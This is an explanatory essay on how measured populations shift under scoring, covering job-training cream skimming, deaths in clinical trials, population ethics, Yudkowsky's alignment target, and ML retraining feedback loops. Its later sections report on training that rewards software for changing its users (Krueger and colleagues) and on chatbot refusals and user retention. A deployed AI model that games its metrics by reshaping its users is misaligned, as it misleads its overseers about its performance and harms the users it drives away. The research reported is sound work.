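In four areas of the National JTPA Study, interviewers asked eligible nonparticipants whether they had heard of the program, using its local name. Only 35% of men, 42% of women and about 47% of young people had. Just 13% of the men both knew about the program and realized they qualified. Some people may have known free training existed without recognizing the name, but many clearly stayed away without any agency turning them down.

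Adults with fewer than 10 years of schooling were less likely to reach acceptance than high school graduates. Lack of awareness accounted for about three-quarters of this gap among women but only a third among men, so decisions by staff or by the applicants themselves could explain more of the gap among men.

Splitting participation into stages can reveal possible selection as well as explain it away. In three of the four groups that Heckman and Smith studied, Black people were more likely than white people to be eligible and to know about the program, but less likely to get through the later stages. Comparing overall participation rates would have hidden this, because Black people's rate was higher. The differences at enrollment could be due to chance in any one group, but Heckman and Smith thought staff discretion might have played a part.

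Even at enrollment, where staff had the most control, Heckman and Smith found only modest evidence of cream skimming. Women on food stamps were about five percentage points less likely to enroll after acceptance, which is consistent with cream skimming. Adults with higher family incomes were more likely to enroll, but perhaps only because they could afford to train without pay.

They consider the differences between areas their best evidence. They argue that areas relying on on-the-job training, where enrollment could be delayed until an employer was found, enrolled a smaller share of the people they had accepted. Their figures fit this only loosely. Jersey City recommended classroom training to a larger share of people than the other three areas did, yet its accepted adults were the least likely to enroll after adjusting for other characteristics.

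Another, more encouraging explanation for the weak evidence is that adjusting the targets discouraged selection. Every state in the study used the Department of Labor's adjustment formula. If it worked, agencies had little to gain by choosing people on the characteristics it covered. These were often the same characteristics the researchers could see. The formula would not have adjusted for anything else, such as motivation, and the researchers would not have detected selection on it.

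### Staff who preferred the hardest cases

*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) examines whom caseworkers accepted at a training center in Corpus Christi, Texas, using good records of everyone who applied over two years. The caseworkers favored the applicants who were least likely to find work. There was only weak evidence that they favored people who would gain more from the program.

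This shows that staff don't always follow their incentives, but not that the incentives had no effect. Suppose half of a center's applicants lack a diploma. Without targets, caseworkers would give these applicants 70% of the places, but pressure to meet targets reduces this to 60%. The center still favors people without diplomas, but fewer of them get a place. Heckman, Smith and Taber suggest that the standards may have partly offset caseworkers' preferences in this way. Whether that is good depends on who would have gained more, the people who lost places or those who got them.

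Barnow and Smith reviewed the wider literature and concluded that performance systems had induced cream skimming. One center's choices, or a comparison of trainees with eligible people, can't show whom staff would have chosen without the standards. A change in the incentive, such as Michigan's reduction in penalties, provides better evidence.

### Measuring the excess

These methods can be applied to the service with 100 people, of whom 80 score 8 and 20 score 3. Suppose eight of the 80 leave during the year (10%) and eight of the 20 (40%). This looks like selection. But suppose also that at similar services with no score to protect, 10% of the higher scorers and 35% of the lower scorers leave. The excess is then

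$$(40 - 10) - (35 - 10) = 5 \text{ percentage points},$$

or one person out of the 20.

The average among those who remain rises from 7.0 to 7.29. Ordinary turnover alone would have raised it to 7.24, which accounts for most of the increase. A funder therefore has good reason to correct the score, with a fixed list or risk adjustment, whether or not anyone is gaming it. Only the remaining 0.05 could justify penalizing the service for driving people out.

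Even the excess is weak evidence for a single small service. With only 20 low scorers, the share who leave has a standard error of about 11 points, so a five-point excess could easily be due to chance. Across 100 such services, the standard error falls to about one point. A funder can therefore learn whether its scoring rule encourages selection across all services long before it can tell which ones are responsible.

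## What should count when an action decides who lives or exists?

When people leave a service, an evaluator can find out how they fare elsewhere and count the result. This is impossible for people who die, because they have no later health, earnings or exam results to record. Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. It differs from ordinary missing data, since a patient who skips a questionnaire still has health that someone could have measured.

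Intention-to-treat analysis alone can't assign an outcome to people who die before theirs is measured. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (Pham, Kahan and colleagues, 2025) applies the ICH addendum's other four strategies to death, including giving death a value and studying only people who would survive under either treatment. Many published trials leave participants who died out of the analysis.

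Suppose the 20 low scorers in the service with 100 people die. The average among survivors is 8.0, up from 7.0, just as it would be if the service had discharged the 20. If an evaluator keeps all 100 on the list and counts each death as 0, the average falls to 6.4.

Leaving out the dead can also make a treatment that saves lives look harmful. Suppose 80 patients would survive and score 8 with or without a treatment, while another 20 would score 3 with it and die without it. Survivors average 7.0 with the treatment and 8.0 without it, so it appears to lower scores by a point, though it saved 20 people and harmed nobody. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, warn that such a comparison may not describe the treatment's effect on any fixed group of people. *The estimands framework*, a guide to the ICH addendum, gives an example of the opposite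 error, in a covid-19 trial that counts days on a ventilator. Patients who die early may spend fewer days on one, which looks like a good result.

The choice of method matters little when the treatments don't affect who dies. Pham and colleagues reanalyzed a trial that gave 686 cancer patients either one dose of radiotherapy or several. By the eighth week, 40% of the single-dose group and 38% of the multiple-dose group had died. On a 100-point scale of overall health, the single-dose group scored about 3 or 4 points lower under every method, and none could rule out a difference of zero. A service that can influence who dies is much harder to evaluate.

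### What value to give a death

If an evaluator gives each death a value of $d$, the death of someone who would otherwise have scored $Y$ changes the average over a list of $n$ people by

$$\frac{d - Y}{n}.$$

The score falls only if $d$, the value given to a death, is below $Y$. If the 20 low scorers die, the average is $6.4 + 0.2d$. This is 6.4 if a death counts as 0. If a death counts as 3, the average is 7.0, and the service loses nothing by letting them die. If a death counts as 5, the average rises to 7.4.

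Medical researchers score death in different ways. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients*, a study of pneumonia, counts the days patients spend alive and out of the hospital in the first 28. A patient who dies in the hospital scores 0, and so does one who goes home after a month. *Effect of P2Y12 Inhibitors on Organ Support–Free Survival in Critically Ill Patients*, a covid-19 trial, scores death as −1 and survival with organ support for all 21 days as 0. That scale only ranks outcomes, so −1 means that death is the worst. If the scores were averaged as ordinary numbers, death would count as only one day worse than surviving with three weeks of organ support.

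Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, note that any choice of value can be controversial. Pham and colleagues think the choice needs input from patients, and point out that each value corresponds to a different question. An extremely low value isn't a safe choice either, because it would reward a hospital for prolonging the life of a patient in severe pain who no longer wanted to live, and it would give a hospice a terrible score however well it cared for people.

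An alternative is to limit the number of deaths. Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie (2026), in *Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population*, model a health system that chooses which patients get a scarce treatment. New patients replace those who die or leave, keeping the population the same size. The researchers realized that the best-scoring policy might withhold treatment from patients with poor prospects, because healthier people would take their places. In the 100-person service, the average would be 7.8 if 20 newcomers with the usual mix of scores replaced the 20 who died.

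Adelman and colleagues therefore cap the expected death rate. Mathematically, this has the same effect as subtracting $\lambda p$ from the reward for each patient, where $p$ is that patient's risk of dying and $\lambda$ depends on how tight the cap is. So whoever sets the cap also puts a value on death, though less openly. If the best-scoring policy would stay under the cap anyway, $\lambda$ is zero and the cap adds no penalty for deaths. A cap on the overall rate also lets the system choose whose deaths make up the total.

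### People who would survive either way

The survivor average causal effect avoids putting a value on death. Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time*, define it as

$$E[\,Y_1 - Y_0 \mid S_1 = S_0 = 1\,],$$

where $S_1$ is 1 if a person would survive with the treatment and $S_0$ is 1 if they would survive without it. It is the average gain among people who would live in both cases. In the example of the treatment that saves 20 lives, it is zero, which is correct for the other 80.

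*Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026) defends this measure for chronic diseases such as ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The same disease process often causes both disability and death, so it makes little sense to estimate how disabled the patients who died would have been had they lived. But the paper recommends reporting survival time alongside the measure, because the measure doesn't count the deaths a treatment prevents or causes.

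How well patients do among those who would survive either way is also hard to estimate, since nobody can see who they are. Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, show how much we can learn from the data. Suppose 90 of every 100 treated patients survive and 54 of them do well, while 80 of every 100 untreated patients survive. If the treatment never kills anyone, 80 of the 90 treated survivors would have lived anyway and the treatment saved the other 10. If those 10 are all doing well, 44 of the 80 are doing well, or 55%. If none of the 10 are, the figure is 54 of 80, or 67.5%. Narrowing this range further requires more assumptions.

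Assuming that treatment never kills anyone may be reasonable for a drug designed to prolong life. The assumption is much less suitable for scoring a service suspected of letting people die, because it rules out the suspected harm in advance.

This score would be unsafe even if it were estimated perfectly, because a policy can do well by people who would survive in any case while causing deaths among everyone else, as Huang and Jiang point out. They therefore look for the policy that does best by the first group while keeping the overall survival rate at least as high as under some existing policy. This requirement protects people less when the existing policy keeps fewer of them alive.

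The group of people who would survive under either treatment also changes during a study. Barnatchez and colleagues explain that those who would survive two years may be quite different from those who would survive six months. A treatment's effect may therefore appear to grow only because each estimate describes a different group of people.

Zhao and colleagues try to include everyone by dividing up each person's time. If a patient would live two years with one treatment and three with another, they compare the patient's health under both treatments over the first two years and describe the third year separately. This can show whether the extra year is good or miserable. But nobody can observe how long the same person would live under each treatment, and a funder who wants a single score still has to decide how much the extra year is worth.

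In *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes*, Bahti, Kahan and colleagues (2025) asked 31 researchers, clinicians, patients and relatives what matters in a method for handling deaths. The participants agreed that it should be accurate, easy to interpret, useful for care and relevant to patients, but they weren't asked which method is best. For a service with some influence over who dies, a fixed list with an openly chosen value for death seems the best of these options. The other methods can describe survivors' health but need a separate measure of survival.

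### The list of lives lived

Hurka's *Average Utilitarianisms* (1982) showed that average utilitarianism's problem with early deaths depends on whether a theory adds or averages first.

He imagined a world where almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, compared with at most 10 for anyone today. One man enjoys only 900. A theory could average happiness across everyone alive at each moment and then add up the moments, or it could add up the happiness in each life and then average the lives.

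Suppose ten people, including this man, each have ten years left. If we leave out the past, which nobody can change, the two theories give these totals.

| | The man lives | Someone kills him now |
|---|---|---|
| Average across people each year, then add up the years | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Add up each life, then average the lives | 9,900 | 9,000 |

Averaging at each moment requires killing him, because everyone still alive is happier than he was. Averaging over whole lives gives no reason to kill him, because his death takes 9,000 units out of his life and the total is still divided among all ten people who have lived, including him.

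This is the logic of intention-to-treat, with birth in place of assignment to a treatment. Because lost years add nothing to a life, a death counts as a loss of exactly the happiness those years would have contained. An early death can still raise the average if the remaining years would have been worse than nothing. Grill finds this intuitive in *The Sum of Averages* (2023), but adds that it doesn't mean anyone should bring the death about.

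Averaging within each life can also reward an early death. Hurka describes someone who has always enjoyed 1,000 units a year and will enjoy 900 from now on. A theory that scores each life by its average year favors killing this person before the decline. A trial that scores patients by their average health while alive has the same flaw. A patient who scores 8 for four years and 4 in the fifth averages 7.2, but would average 8 by dying at the end of the fourth. Adding the yearly scores instead ranks the longer life higher, 36 to 32.

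Averaging over whole lives has a different fault. In another of Hurka's examples, people have so far averaged 100,000 units over a lifetime. Then winter disappears, and later lives will contain only 90,000, still far more than the 1,000 that the best lives contain today. If as many people live after the change as before it, the average falls to 95,000. The theory therefore requires everyone to stop having children and let humanity die out.

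Because people stay on the list of lives lived after they die, a service scored on that list would have no reason to let happy people die. It would still have a reason to stop people from coming into existence if their lives would be below average. A theory that averages at each moment doesn't favor extinction here, because years with no one alive would add nothing to its total.

### People who are not on the list yet

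One way to remove this incentive is to close the list today, with everyone now alive on it. Future people would then not affect the score. Creating 100 people who score 8 would leave the score at 7.0, whereas it raised the plain average in the earlier example.

But neglecting future people also doesn't lower the score. A policy that raised everyone alive from 7.0 to 7.1 and lowered the next hundred people from 7 to 1 would improve it. So would a policy that created a hundred people whose lives were worse than nothing, if this benefited the present population even slightly.

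Some philosophers limit whose interests count, roughly as a fixed cohort limits whose outcomes count. Presentism counts only people who exist when someone makes a choice. Necessitarianism counts people who will exist whatever the choice, including some who aren't born yet. Over long periods the two may hardly differ, because almost any large decision affects who meets whom and when they have children. Thomas (2016) notes in *Topics in Population Ethics* that practically everything we do affects, or might affect, who eventually exists.

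The best defense of these views is that failing to create a happy person deprives nobody. Thomas quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In an example Thomas gives, the Earth will be vaporized next year, killing everyone painlessly. The people now alive can prevent this and allow a thousand more generations to live good lives, but only by enduring suffering that is slightly worse for each of them than a painless death. An obvious reading of Narveson's principle implies that they should accept annihilation, whereas they should endure the suffering if more good lives make the world better.

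People disagree strongly about this example, so it doesn't settle the matter. Thomas thinks a more serious problem is that neutrality about creating good lives can easily lead to neutrality between creating good lives and creating bad ones.

Many people accept the Asymmetry, which Tarsney and colleagues describe as the claim that we never have to create additional good lives but must not create bad ones. An evaluator could build this into a closed list by subtracting points for any new life that is worse than nothing. But if bad lives lower the score and good ones never raise it, even a wonderful future with a few miserable people in it scores worse than no future at all.

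The deduction also doesn't cover people whose lives are hard but worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a woman who can have a child now whose life will be fairly difficult but worth living. If she waits, which would be little or no burden to her, she will have a different child with a much better life. Most people think she should wait. The non-identity problem is that having the first child nevertheless seems to wrong nobody, since that child is glad to be alive and would otherwise never have existed.

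Suppose the first child would score 4 and the second 8. Presentism gives this difference no weight because neither child is alive now, and necessitarianism gives it none because whether each will exist depends on what the woman does. The penalty for bad lives doesn't apply either, because both lives are good. A theory that counts everyone who ever lives can compare 4 with 8 even though the scores belong to different people.

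An evaluator could instead list places that people will fill later. A school district can promise to count whoever is in ninth grade in 2040 without knowing their names. If the list had a place for the woman's next child, waiting would raise the score from 4 to 8. To cover everyone, the evaluator could start a new list each year for the people born that year.

### A new list for every year

Grill defends a theory of this kind. It averages the lifetime well-being of everyone born in a given year and then adds up the years. If $a_t$ is the average for people born in year $t$, the value of a population is

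$$V = \sum_t a_t.$$

This removes Hurka's reason for extinction. A generation whose members have 90,000 units each adds 90,000 to the sum, however well its ancestors lived. Grill particularly wanted to avoid the Egyptology objection, which is that the value of having a child today shouldn't depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Grill assigns people to the year of their birth because other methods can give a higher total when someone dies early. Suppose two people are born in the same year and live to 80, one with a lifetime score of 90 and the other with a score of 50. If each year's value were the average lifetime score of the people alive that year, the total would be 80 × 70 = 5,600. If the second person died at 70 with a score of 48, the total would be 70 × 69 + 10 × 90 = 5,730, which is 130 higher even though that person's life is worse. If both lives count only in the year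 of birth, the same death lowers the value for that year from 70 to 69.

The weakness of this method is that moving births between years can raise the sum without helping anyone. In the three-person example from Tarsney and colleagues, delaying one birth goes along with a one-point loss for everyone, yet Grill's total rises from 37 to 45. The same can happen with 100 people, for example if delaying 20 births takes half a point from everyone.

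| | Born in year 1 | Born in year 2 | Sum of the two averages | Average over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 60 at 8, 20 at 5 (average 7.25) | 20 at 2 (average 2) | 9.25 | 6.2 |
| 20 births delayed | 60 at 7.5 (average 7.5) | 20 at 4.5, 20 at 1.5 (average 3) | 10.5 | 5.7 |

Both yearly averages rise through the Will Rogers effect, described earlier for cancer stages.

One could reply that a child conceived a year later would be a different person, so the move has made nobody worse off. Tarsney and colleagues answer that the theory would then imply that it is better to create the worse-off child even though this leaves everyone else worse off, which is even harder to accept than Parfit's case. They also object more broadly that people matter for their own sake, while a group of people born in the same year cannot have interests.

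They also doubt that Grill has escaped the Egyptology objection. On Grill's view, an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the happiness of Egyptians born at the same time, whom she could never have heard of.

Weighting each year by the number of births would remove the reward for moving people, but the result would be the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. Dividing that total by the number of people gives the ordinary average over lives, by which extinction would again be the best choice in Hurka's example. Using the total instead leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than any given population with wonderful lives.

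Grill's sum has a similar problem with long futures. On his figures, five billion years of lives at level 1, which is barely better than nothing, are worth as much as five million years at level 1,000. He thinks one can either accept this or give extra weight to high averages.

Grill thinks his averaging theory suits only future people with good lives, and that people now alive and future people with bad lives need different treatment. This keeps present people's scores from depending on how others are doing. But it doesn't answer the objection about moving births, since everyone in the table could be a future person with a good life. It also requires some way to weigh present people against future ones, which he leaves to later work.

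### Whose wishes should a superintelligence follow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a goal for a superintelligence based on the wishes of a closed list of people, the humans who already exist. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the system would do what these people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act only where most of them would agree. He intends the proposal for a time when people can reliably give an AI such a complicated goal, not for the first advanced system.

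The list determines whose wishes the system consults, but not whose welfare it protects. Future people could still do well if people now alive would, after reflection, want them to.

Arbital gives three main reasons for consulting only existing humans. First, "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without much argument. Second, it includes everyone in the current political process, and those outside that process, such as the dead, can't protest or withdraw their support. Third, if it would be right to consult animals, aliens or the dead as well, existing humans would want this after reflection, so the system could still do it. Including those groups from the start could make a mistake permanent.

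The article makes an exception to the argument from protest by including young children and uncontacted tribes, though they have no say in the project either. One reason it gives is that they will live in the future that the system shapes. People born later will too, possibly for much longer. The article has no section on them, though a reader's comment imagines someone with many children who wants future generations to have a vote.

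There is a good reason to leave out people born later that the article doesn't mention. If people born later had a vote, anyone able to create enough people who shared their wishes could control the outcome. Closing the list removes this incentive to create people. It also leaves people created later entirely dependent on the goodwill of those already on the list.

Arbital considers how this could go wrong if 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would choose a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests that the system also work out what the project's contributors would want after reflection, and use that only to approve or reject the plan based on everyone's wishes. If the contributors rejected it, the system would start again without the wishes of anyone who, given unchecked power, would not care about others. If they rejected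 that plan too, the system would shut down.

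## Do learning systems reshape the population they are scored on?

A company that runs a speech recognizer or a news feed usually scores its software on whoever is using it at the time and retrains it on their data. People who get poor results tend to leave, and their departure can raise the average over current users, just as a clinic's average improves when its sickest patients drop out.

### How a minority disappears from the data

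*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can happen unintentionally. Developers usually train software to minimize its average loss, or error, across all users. A small group, such as people with an unusual accent, contributes little to that average, so the software serves it worse. Some of its members quit, the next version learns from fewer of them, and it serves those who remain even worse.

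Suppose group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users in round $t$ and an average loss of $R_k$. A fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of them stay, and $b_k$ new people join. The next round then has

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k^{(t)}) + b_k$$

users from that group, and the developers retrain the software on everyone present.

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A software product has a single setting between 0 and 1. At launch, 800 users want it at 0 and 200 want it at 1. Each user's error is the squared distance between the setting and the value they want, and the share of each group that quits each round equals that group's error. Each round, 40 new users who want 0 and 10 who want 1 join. The setting that minimizes average error is the average of the values current users want, which is 0.2 at launch.

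| Round | Users who want 0 | Users who want 1 | Error, want 0 | Error, want 1 | Average error, current users | Average error, launch mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 800 | 200 | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 808 | 82 | 0.008 | 0.824 | 0.084 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 841 | 24 | 0.001 | 0.944 | 0.027 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 880 | 11 | 0.000 | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.195 |

After three rounds, average error among current users has fallen by 92%. But with the two groups held at their original 80:20 weights, as in the last column, average error has risen by about a fifth.

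The groups don't have to start out unequal. If 100 people from each group joined every round, a split of 400 and 400 would in principle last indefinitely. But if chance makes it 402 and 398, the setting moves slightly toward the larger group, and its lead grows from four people to five in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues worked out when an even split is unstable in this way. In one of their simulations, two groups began with 1,000 users each and a classifier that served both well, but after 500 rounds one group had almost no users left.

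### Training for the people served worst

Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, replaces the ordinary average with a worst case. The developers consider every way of reweighting current users within a set limit, and train the software to do well under the least favorable one. In practice, this means choosing a threshold $\eta$, ignoring every loss $\ell$ below it, and minimizing

$$E\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\big],$$

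the average squared excess over the threshold. Squaring gives the most weight to the people served worst. The developers don't need to know who belongs to which group, but they do need a lower bound on the size of the smallest group they want to protect.

In the example, this method moves the setting to 0.5, where both groups have an error of 0.25. The mix stays at 80:20, but a quarter of each group now leaves every round. After three rounds the software has 538 users, compared with 892 under ordinary retraining. The trade-off is this severe only because the software has one setting for everyone, but the example shows that keeping the mix constant is not enough. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, point out that a measure of disparity between groups can stay low while every group shrinks to nothing. They instead track the share of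 each group's whole population that takes part, counting people who have quit in the denominator.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested their robust method with people. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions, and asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets in one of the two dialects and say whether they would keep using the system. When the researchers fed these answers into the update rule, the robust method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85, with little loss to the majority. The researchers used real answers but simulated the departures, and they assigned workers a dialect whether or not they spoke it.

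The method has a weakness in practical use because people who deliberately feed a system nonsense also have high losses, and training would prioritize reducing those losses. Also, no training method can protect a group once it has disappeared from the data.

### Why people leave and where they go

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) used a similar update rule to study software that must treat two groups equally in some respect. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, once a group's share of users starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking. Several common fairness rules fail to prevent this because they equalize something other than what makes people leave. For instance, applicants may abandon a lender because it rejects them, while users of a speech recognizer leave because it gets their words wrong. Equal error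 rates could help retain the speech recognizer's users but do little to retain the lender's applicants. Developers therefore need to know why people left as well as which group they belonged to.

People who leave one service may also find a better one. In the example, a rival that set its software to 1 would attract everyone who wanted 1, and both groups could have an error of zero. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyzes markets of this kind, in which people drift toward services that suit them and each service retrains on the users it has. The paper proves that average error across everyone in the market, which is a fixed list of people, never rises. The average at any one service can still rise or fall.

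In the stable outcomes, each group usually ends up with a single service. Adding services reduces total error but can leave some groups with worse service, as happened in a simulation with 50 groups. A small group may also still have to use software designed for others. Dean and colleagues suggest that language models might specialize too, with one receiving more creative requests and another more homework questions. Each model's average rating would then depend partly on who used it and for what.

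These results depend on the assumed rates at which people leave, and they aren't evidence that minorities have left any particular product for this reason.

### Software that gains by changing its users

In the models so far, people leave as a side effect of retraining. Krueger and colleagues asked whether training could favor software *because* it changed its users. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's data that the system itself causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces crashes. It is a problem when developers wanted better predictions for their existing users, but the users became easier to predict instead.

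They designed simple tests to detect whether a training method rewards this. In one, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| | Previous move: defect | Previous move: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the program's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect every time. For a service, defecting would mean doing today's job as well as possible, and cooperating would mean doing it slightly worse to have easier clients tomorrow.

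In a second test, a program predicts two random numbers, both zero on average. If its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 instead of 0 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier.

Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this loop, programs often failed the tests, especially when there were many copies. A copy that happened to cooperate created better conditions for itself and scored higher, so the loop duplicated it. Other clinics could come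 to imitate the one with the long intake form in the same way.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed without the outer loop in three of five runs, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because the program tended to repeat its last move, cooperation usually followed cooperation and so appeared to be rewarded. Developers therefore can't assume that software trained only on immediate rewards will ignore the later benefits of changing its users.

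Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Its users became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and they came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among versions more than 60% accurate, those trained with population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate versions trained without it.

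### Swapping environments between learners

The proposed remedy was to train several programs in separate copies of the environment and move each program to a different copy at every step. If a program improves its surroundings, the benefit then goes to the next program placed there, so the first gains no advantage over its competitors. A school district could do something similar by moving head teachers every year, so that a head who pushed out weak pupils in the autumn would not be there to benefit from the summer's exam results.

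Swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of ordinary training in the two simple tests, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time in some cases with small populations and frequent replacement. Swapping did not work in the news recommender. Part of the reason may be that it only removes a reward for making users change, and these users changed in response to any recommender.

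It would also be awkward to use in practice, because the copies must not influence one another. A company would need several separate groups of users, and most companies have only one. Krueger and colleagues' experiments were all simulations, so they provide evidence about what training methods can reward, but little evidence of how often commercial recommenders drive people away.

### Counting everyone in an online experiment

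Technology companies have long used one of the remedies from medicine. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2022), written at Apple, explains how to apply intention-to-treat analysis to these tests.

Wong and colleagues give the example of an online store that adds a video to a product page. To see it, a shopper must have the latest app, successfully download a settings file, visit the page and click on the video. Comparing people who watched it with people who didn't would repeat the mistake of as-treated analysis, because shoppers decide whether to watch. The store can only randomize whether the video is available, so Wong and colleagues compare everyone in each group who reached the page, whether or not they played the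 video.

Only the group with the video needs to download the settings file, so leaving out people whose downloads fail would remove those with weak connections from that group alone. These people may also buy less, so their absence could bias the comparison without anyone noticing. The store avoids this by recording each person's assignment before the download starts.

Analysts can detect such losses by checking for a sample ratio mismatch, a difference between the planned and actual split of users that is too large to be chance. Suppose a company assigns 50,000 people to each version, but its data include only 49,000 from the new one. A gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 700 tests. If 70% of the people assigned to each version were satisfied and the missing 1,000 were all dissatisfied, the new version would appear to satisfy 71.4% of its users.

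Microsoft found such mismatches in about 6% of its A/B tests, and reports that they used to affect about 10% of LinkedIn's tests that counted only users who met some condition. If a mismatch appears in a filtered group but not among all users, lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises analysts to suspect the filter.

*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) recommends checking new and returning users separately. A mismatch only among returning users can be left over from a fault in the experiment, but it can also mean that one version is changing who comes back. An analyst testing a button may regard that as contaminated data, but it would be the most important result of the test for someone worried about incentives to shape the population.

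Equal numbers don't guarantee that the groups are still alike, as Bywaters warned about clinical trials. A company could lose 1,000 satisfied customers from one version and 1,000 angry ones from the other, and a comparison of group sizes would show no mismatch.

### Lists, weights and holdouts

A company could apply a fixed cohort to its software by listing everyone who was using it at launch. The easiest way to do this is to save a sample of their requests and test each new release on it. In the one-setting example, this produces the last column of the table, which shows damage that does not show up in the ordinary average.

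But saved requests measure how well the software would serve the people who left, which may differ from how they are doing now. If the 200 people who wanted 1 have all found a rival that suits them, they are better off than before, but the saved requests still give an error of 0.975. Learning how former users are doing requires contacting them. The list also omits people who tried the software before launch and never came back, and people who never tried it.

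Another option is to weight current users so that they match a reference population. In an example from Wong and colleagues, one type of user is half as common as another in the reference population. Only 10% of the first type reach the page, compared with 50% of the second, so the first type is a tenth as common as the second among people who reach it. Dividing each person's result by the chance that someone of their type reaches the page restores the original proportions, so each user of the first type counts five times as much as a user of the second.

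Weighting becomes unreliable when few members of a group remain. By the third round of the example, only 11 users who want 1 remain, ten of whom have just joined, and each would have to count as much as 19 users who want 0. In a real product, the members of a group who stay are also likely to be those who mind the product's faults least, and weighting them more heavily won't show what those who left thought.

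*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measured this second problem in a live system at Microsoft's advertising business. It studied a score that predicts whether an ad is relevant to a search. The score's average error was less than 2 percentage points across all candidate ads, but about 8 points among the ads that survived later filtering. Nearly all of the increase arose because the surviving ads were less relevant than other ads with the same score, rather than because the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring ads had changed.

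The arithmetic is the same for these ads as for people. Restoring the original mix of scores would have left almost all of the error. Somani and colleagues refitted the score to the surviving ads, which reduced the error just before the auction by 60% to 71% in a live test across two regions. That is the right solution for an auction, which involves only the surviving ads. A company that refitted its predictions to its remaining users would likewise make the predictions more accurate for those users, but it would do nothing for anyone who had left.

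With a random holdout, the company doesn't have to guess about former users or use weights. It keeps a randomly chosen group of users on the launch version and compares them with everyone else, counting people in either group who quit. The holdout provides a measured counterfactual baseline, whereas a penalty for departing from what would have happened if the software had done nothing relies on an imagined one.

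In the example, suppose the outcome is whether a launch user is still there three rounds later. The old setting of 0.2 would keep 72% of them and ordinary retraining would keep 76%, so retraining looks better in the holdout comparison. But of the 200 people who wanted 1, the old setting would keep about nine, and retraining fewer than one. In an overall rate, a small gain in a large group can outweigh a large loss in a small one, so the company would have to look at the groups separately to see the loss.

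### Which chatbot users leave

The best recent evidence on language models concerns what people do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of conversations with 15 deployed models. A model's output is partly random, so it sometimes refuses one request and answers an almost identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after the refusal and after the answer.

Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 release of GPT-4, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 release. These are old models on platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to current products.

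A simple comparison can greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive people away, as it can with patients leaving accountable care organizations. People who had received a refusal from the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than people who hadn't. After adjustment for what they had asked, the difference was 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the gap arose because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

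Kireyev measured whether people continued a conversation, not whether they stopped using the product. Still, a company that asks for ratings only at the end of long conversations will collect fewer ratings from people whose requests its model refused. Some of those departures are desirable, because the person wanted help with something harmful. Rewarding developers for keeping conversations going would encourage them to make the model refuse less, and Kireyev warns against using the method that way.

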